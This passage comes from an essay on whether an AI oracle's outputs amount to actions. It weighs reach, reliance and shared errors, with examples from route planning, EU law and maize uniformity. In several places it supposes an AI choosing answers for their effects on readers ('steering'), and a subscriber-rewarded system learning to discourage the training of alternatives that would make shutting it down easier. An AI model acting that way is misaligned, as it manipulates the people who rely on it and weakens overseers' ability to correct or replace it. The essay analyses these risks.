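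The criterion is hard to choose in less one-sided cases. Few people would object to a regulator that prefers the calm forecast. But suppose an election is close and undecided voters like to back the winner. A forecast of victory for either candidate would then come true, so whoever writes the criterion for choosing between the forecasts helps to decide the election. Auditing would make that choice visible, which is better than leaving it to an accident of training, but it would not make the choice neutral. The scaffold could refuse to publish either forecast, if the audit allows that and a less careful forecaster doesn't publish one instead.

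### What the condition has to cover

The bank case meets the defender's condition only if we judge the score by whether readers can change what it measures, rather than by its name. The warehouse robot case doesn't meet the condition, because the oracle's training rewarded only true statements and its answer was the same whatever its reader intended. The selection for effects came from the owner's question, and installing the answer produced those effects. Neither the owner nor the developers had rewarded the oracle for changing the warehouse.

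So the condition has to cover how people use outputs as well as how developers train the system. It has to cover what questions people ask the system, whether they or a machine carry out its answers, whether the system receives the results, and how people decide which version to keep. Veedrac's script fails the condition in two ways, because it executes the model's answers and gives the model new questions.

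Widening the condition in this way still doesn't make a calculator's outputs count as actions. If someone wires a calculator into a program that trades shares for profit, the program selects its trades for their effects, but the calculator only does sums that any other calculator could have done. The trading program meets the condition, and people already treat trading programs as things that act.

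A service that forecasts tomorrow's temperature can safely choose its methods by how accurate they turn out to be, because its readers can't change the temperature. It could not safely do this if it began forecasting how many people would die in a heatwave. Research on forecast errors and deaths suggests that an alarming forecast would lead people to check on elderly neighbours and stay indoors, while a mild one would not. Even if the service used the same computers, staff and scoring rule for both forecasts, only the accuracy of the death forecast would depend on how readers responded to it.

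## The reply that danger requires wide reach

A forecast of heat deaths can change the number of deaths only if many people hear it. A defender of the outputs-are-actions argument could therefore reply that outputs are dangerous only when they reach many people. On this view, a pocket calculator is harmless because it gives answers to one person at a time, but an AI system that advises half a continent has large effects on the world, whatever its developers trained it to do.

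### Readers, reliance and shared errors

Reach depends on the number of readers, the share of them who act on an answer without checking it elsewhere, and how much they make the same mistakes because they rely on the same source.

The number of readers and their reliance determine the average harm from errors. If *N* people receive an answer, a share *r* of them act on it, the answer is wrong with probability *p*, and each person who acts on a wrong answer suffers harm *h*, then

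average harm = *N* × *r* × *p* × *h*.

This formula leaves out whether errors coincide, which has a large effect on the worst case. Suppose 100,000 people ask whether they can take a new medicine with a common painkiller. They all follow the answer they get, and a wrong answer makes a person ill. In one version, 1,000 pharmacists advise 100 people each and make their mistakes independently. In the other, a single AI system gives everyone the same answer. Every adviser has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

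| | 1,000 independent pharmacists | One AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody is ill | about 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance that more than 2,500 are ill | less than 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100,000 are ill | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

The average harm is equal only if each illness does the same damage however many other people are ill. Suppose the hospitals can treat 2,500 of these patients, and anyone they turn away dies. With the pharmacists, the hospitals can almost always treat everyone. With the AI system, there is a 1 in 100 chance that 97,500 people die, which is an average of 975 deaths. Even an AI system ten times as accurate as the pharmacists, which would make only 100 people ill on average, would cause about 98 deaths on average.

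Real advisers usually share some of their mistakes but not all. If the pharmacists all consult one reference book, and half of their mistakes come from it, there is a 1 in 200 chance that everybody falls ill. Similarly, a thousand health apps built on one language model may each add mistakes of their own, but if the model consistently gets something wrong, a patient won't discover the error by comparing two of the apps. Calculating machines can share errors too. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor was found to get certain divisions slightly wrong, and a second Pentium would have given the same wrong answers.

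A shared source has the advantage that one correction reaches everybody, whereas a thousand pharmacists would each have to hear about the mistake.

### How many people the large services reach

The number of readers is the easiest component to look up, because European law requires search engines and online platforms to publish how many people use them in the European Union. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, ChatGPT's search features averaged about 185.6 million monthly users there in the six months to 30 September 2026. The figure excludes people who use ChatGPT without those features. Bing had about 155 million in the second half of 2025, according to Microsoft's *EU Digital Services Act information*.

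Google Search is larger, but it is hard to say by how much. Google's *Information about Monthly Active Recipients under the Digital Services Act (EU)* (2025) gives a monthly average of 355.7 million signed-in accounts and 424.4 million signed-out sessions for the second half of 2024. The total is far more than the EU's population of about 449 million. Google warns that it may count one person many times, and that its figures are not comparable with other companies'. Wikipedia has been on the EU's list of very large online platforms since 2023, and platforms on that list must have at least 45 million users a month.

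AI-written answers now reach audiences of similar size. Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, had passed a billion monthly users worldwide. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports more than 2.5 billion for AI Overviews, Google's search summaries.

These figures are weak evidence of reliance, because someone who looks up one capital city a month counts as much as someone who asks ChatGPT about every symptom. The Pew study of American browsing suggests that many people stop at the summary, but people can do that without acting on it.

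### Advice that changes the traffic

Route planning shows how reach alone can make advice affect the world, because the best route depends on where other drivers go. Suppose 1,000 drivers can choose between two roads. Each road takes 10 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 drivers on it, so if the drivers split evenly, every trip takes 20 minutes. A navigation app then detects that the east road is slightly faster and sends all its users there, while the other drivers still split evenly.

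| Share of drivers using the app | Drivers on the east road | Minutes by the east road | Minutes by the west road | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 550 | 21 | 19 | 20.1 |
| 60% | 800 | 26 | 14 | 23.6 |

The app uses the same method in both rows. With few users, its forecast of about 20 minutes is nearly right. With many users, the forecast is off by six minutes because so many drivers acted on it, and the app has sent them down the slower road. A real app would soon detect the jam and start sending drivers west, but it would still be responding to traffic that it had partly caused.

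Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, analyse this feedback mathematically. In their model, some drivers follow an app's live recommendations and the rest have fixed preferences. They prove that the traffic settles into a stable state, but in some of these states part of the traffic is stuck in a queue at the start. Whether this queue forms is related to how many drivers use the app.

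Simulations of real road networks suggest that routing advice can badly affect residents of a few streets while hardly affecting most streets. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) models the San Francisco Bay Area with every driver rerouting in response to traffic. About 7,000 kilometres of local streets received extra cars, and on three quarters of that length the increase was fewer than six vehicles over the morning peak. But 110 kilometres of local streets became newly congested.

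*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) finds that simulated drivers' routes become less diverse as more of them follow a navigation service. Different services can also recommend different routes, because they use different criteria and traffic records. In one of the paper's examples, the services' routes overlapped by 48 per cent on average, and in another by only 13 per cent. So drivers' routes should coincide less in a city where they use several services than in one where they all use the same service.

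The best measurement on real roads comes from a Google experiment described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). The company picked roughly 100 often-congested stretches of road in each of ten American cities. Over six months, it alternated between days with the ordinary Google Maps algorithm and days with a version that steered drivers away from those stretches when another route took about as long. The new version changed the recommended route for fewer than 2 per cent of trips.

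Speeds on the chosen stretches rose by about 2 per cent, and fuel use per mile or kilometre fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. Across all the roads that gained or lost traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent. Drivers who didn't use Google Maps benefited too. These gains are small, and they were reported by the company that makes the product, but the alternating days make it unlikely that something else caused them.

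Google Maps had much the same users on both kinds of day, and they presumably relied on it as much. On the altered days, however, its rule for choosing routes favoured some for their effect on traffic. The app's reach let that rule influence the cities, but Google's engineers chose the rule's aim. They could have used the same reach to send drivers past a sponsor's petrol stations.

Wide reach also helps a company that already rewards reader response to optimize more finely, because it makes it easier to learn how readers respond. Suppose the company that scored its mole app on return visits could raise the share of readers who return from 30 to 30.3 per cent with a slightly more alarming wording. By a standard rule of thumb, it would need about 370,000 readers for each wording to have a good chance of detecting the difference. An app with 10,000 users would have too few, while a service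 with 100 million could run hundreds of such tests at once and keep every wording that worked.

### How European law uses reach

The EU's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The other two search engines in that category are Google and Bing, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Classifies ChatGPT As A Search Engine*. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid service that qualifies because it can search the web in response to a prompt,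 and has now designated 28 services.

By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, public security, minors and users' health, among other things. Independent auditors will check its work. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* puts the maximum fine at 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

Whether a website passes the threshold can depend on how its users are counted. Technius, the company behind the website Stripchat, reported about 31 million users, well below the threshold, after removing 49 per cent of its visitors because they had left after a single page. The Commission rejected that deduction and used a figure of about 62 million, well above the threshold. As Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) explains, the EU's General Court held in October 2026 that the Commission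 could do this if it gave sufficient reasons, although no rule prescribes a method.

The threshold also doesn't depend on how a service chooses what to show. Wikipedia is on the same list as social networks that rank posts by how users respond. This makes sense for a law about accountability, because a mistake on a service with 50 million users can do a lot of damage whatever caused it. But it means we can't tell from a designation whether a service steers its readers.

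The EU's AI Act combines reach with capability in its definition of systemic risk (Article 3(65)). The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on those models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

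The word "or" means that a model can qualify through foreseeable harm without wide reach. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which developers can add up before anyone uses the model. Reach is one of the criteria in Annex XIII that the Commission applies when it decides whether to designate a model. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and it also lists the number of registered end-users. The Act's drafters evidently thought reach was relevant to the danger of a capable model but did not make it a requirement.

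### Wide reach without loss of control

Defenders would add the condition of wide reach to exempt calculators, but some calculators meet it. The calculator app that comes with a popular phone is one program with hundreds of millions of users, who hardly ever check it. If it had a fault, they would all get the same wrong answer. The app scores very highly on all three components, yet nobody could lose control of it.

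Encyclopedias and search engines show the same thing with more influential content. Wikipedia articles have changed how chemists write and which decisions judges cite, and the order of search results can sway undecided people in experiments. But Wikipedia's volunteers can correct a page at any time, and Google's engineers can change a ranking. Wide reach makes the errors of these services more harmful, and it would make any steering more powerful, but it doesn't produce steering. So reach isn't sufficient for the dangers of an agent.

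### One reader may be enough

Wide reach isn't necessary for danger either. Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle to design a microbe that digests plastic waste, and then builds it. The microbe escapes, spreads through the oceans and kills the plankton on which fisheries depend. The oracle gave one answer to one reader, but the disaster could still have come about in any of three ways. The oracle might have misjudged what the microbe would eat (error), someone at the laboratory might have wanted the plankton to die (misuse), or the oracle might have chosen the design for its effects, expecting the laboratory to build it (steering).

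A defender might reply that the microbe had enormous reach even if the answer did not. But if an output's reach also includes everything that follows from it, "wide reach" just means "large effects", and it becomes trivially true that large harms require wide reach.

The defender could appeal to reliance instead, since the laboratory trusted the oracle completely. This is a better reply, because the laboratory might have caught the problem if it had run its own tests first. But people rely just as completely on calculators, so reliance can't be what makes a system dangerous in the way an agent is.

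The laboratory case is also relevant to safeguards that restrict who can use a model. When Anthropic limits Mythos to approved organizations, it excludes most potential readers, including novices who could do little with a correct answer. The remaining readers are the ones best able to build what the model describes. Restricting access is still sensible, since Anthropic can vet a few organizations more carefully than it can vet the public, but the number of readers excluded is a poor measure of how much the restriction reduces the danger.

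### Catastrophe through dependence

Wide reach matters most to the separate argument that a catastrophe could arise without an agent if enough people came to depend on one source. People adopt the source because it is usually better than the alternatives. The alternatives then decline, for example when pharmacists retire and nobody trains replacements. An error in the source affects everyone who relies on it, and few people are left who can notice the error or manage without the source.

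By 1970 most American maize carried the same inherited trait, which spared seed companies the labour of removing tassels by hand. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of a fungus, which destroyed about 15 per cent of that year's harvest. Each farmer had made a reasonable choice of seed, and no one was pursuing a goal at the farmers' expense. An advisory service that told every farmer to plant the best-performing variety could produce the same uniformity.

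The maize crop recovered within a couple of years because seed companies still had the older kind of seed to return to. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether alternatives survive. They might not if an AI system were so much cheaper and better than human experts that nobody paid to keep the experts in practice. The Horizon prosecutions show this danger on a smaller scale, because in some cases the court's only evidence of a shortfall was Horizon's own balance.

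It is harder to see how a shared error could become a catastrophe for a whole society, since people would notice many mistakes first. If a medical system gave everyone bad advice about painkillers, hospitals would fill up within days and doctors would look for the cause. The worst errors would be slow to show, as when a drug's harm appears 20 years later, or would leave no time for correction. Suppose two rival governments ask the same system how likely the other is to attack this week. It tells both 30 per cent, which is accurate at the time, and each puts its forces on alert. Each alert makes the other government more likely to attack, and a war could begin before anyone asked the system again. This could happen even though the system had only two readers and its developers could have scored it on accuracy alone.

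Dependence can also make a system hard to switch off, which is part of what people fear from agents. A country that relied on one system for its medical advice, crop planning and bookkeeping would suffer badly if it shut the system down. But if the government spent five years training doctors and accountants, a shutdown would do less harm each year, and the system would not adapt to counter the training. A system rewarded for keeping its subscribers, by contrast, might learn to give answers that discouraged the training.
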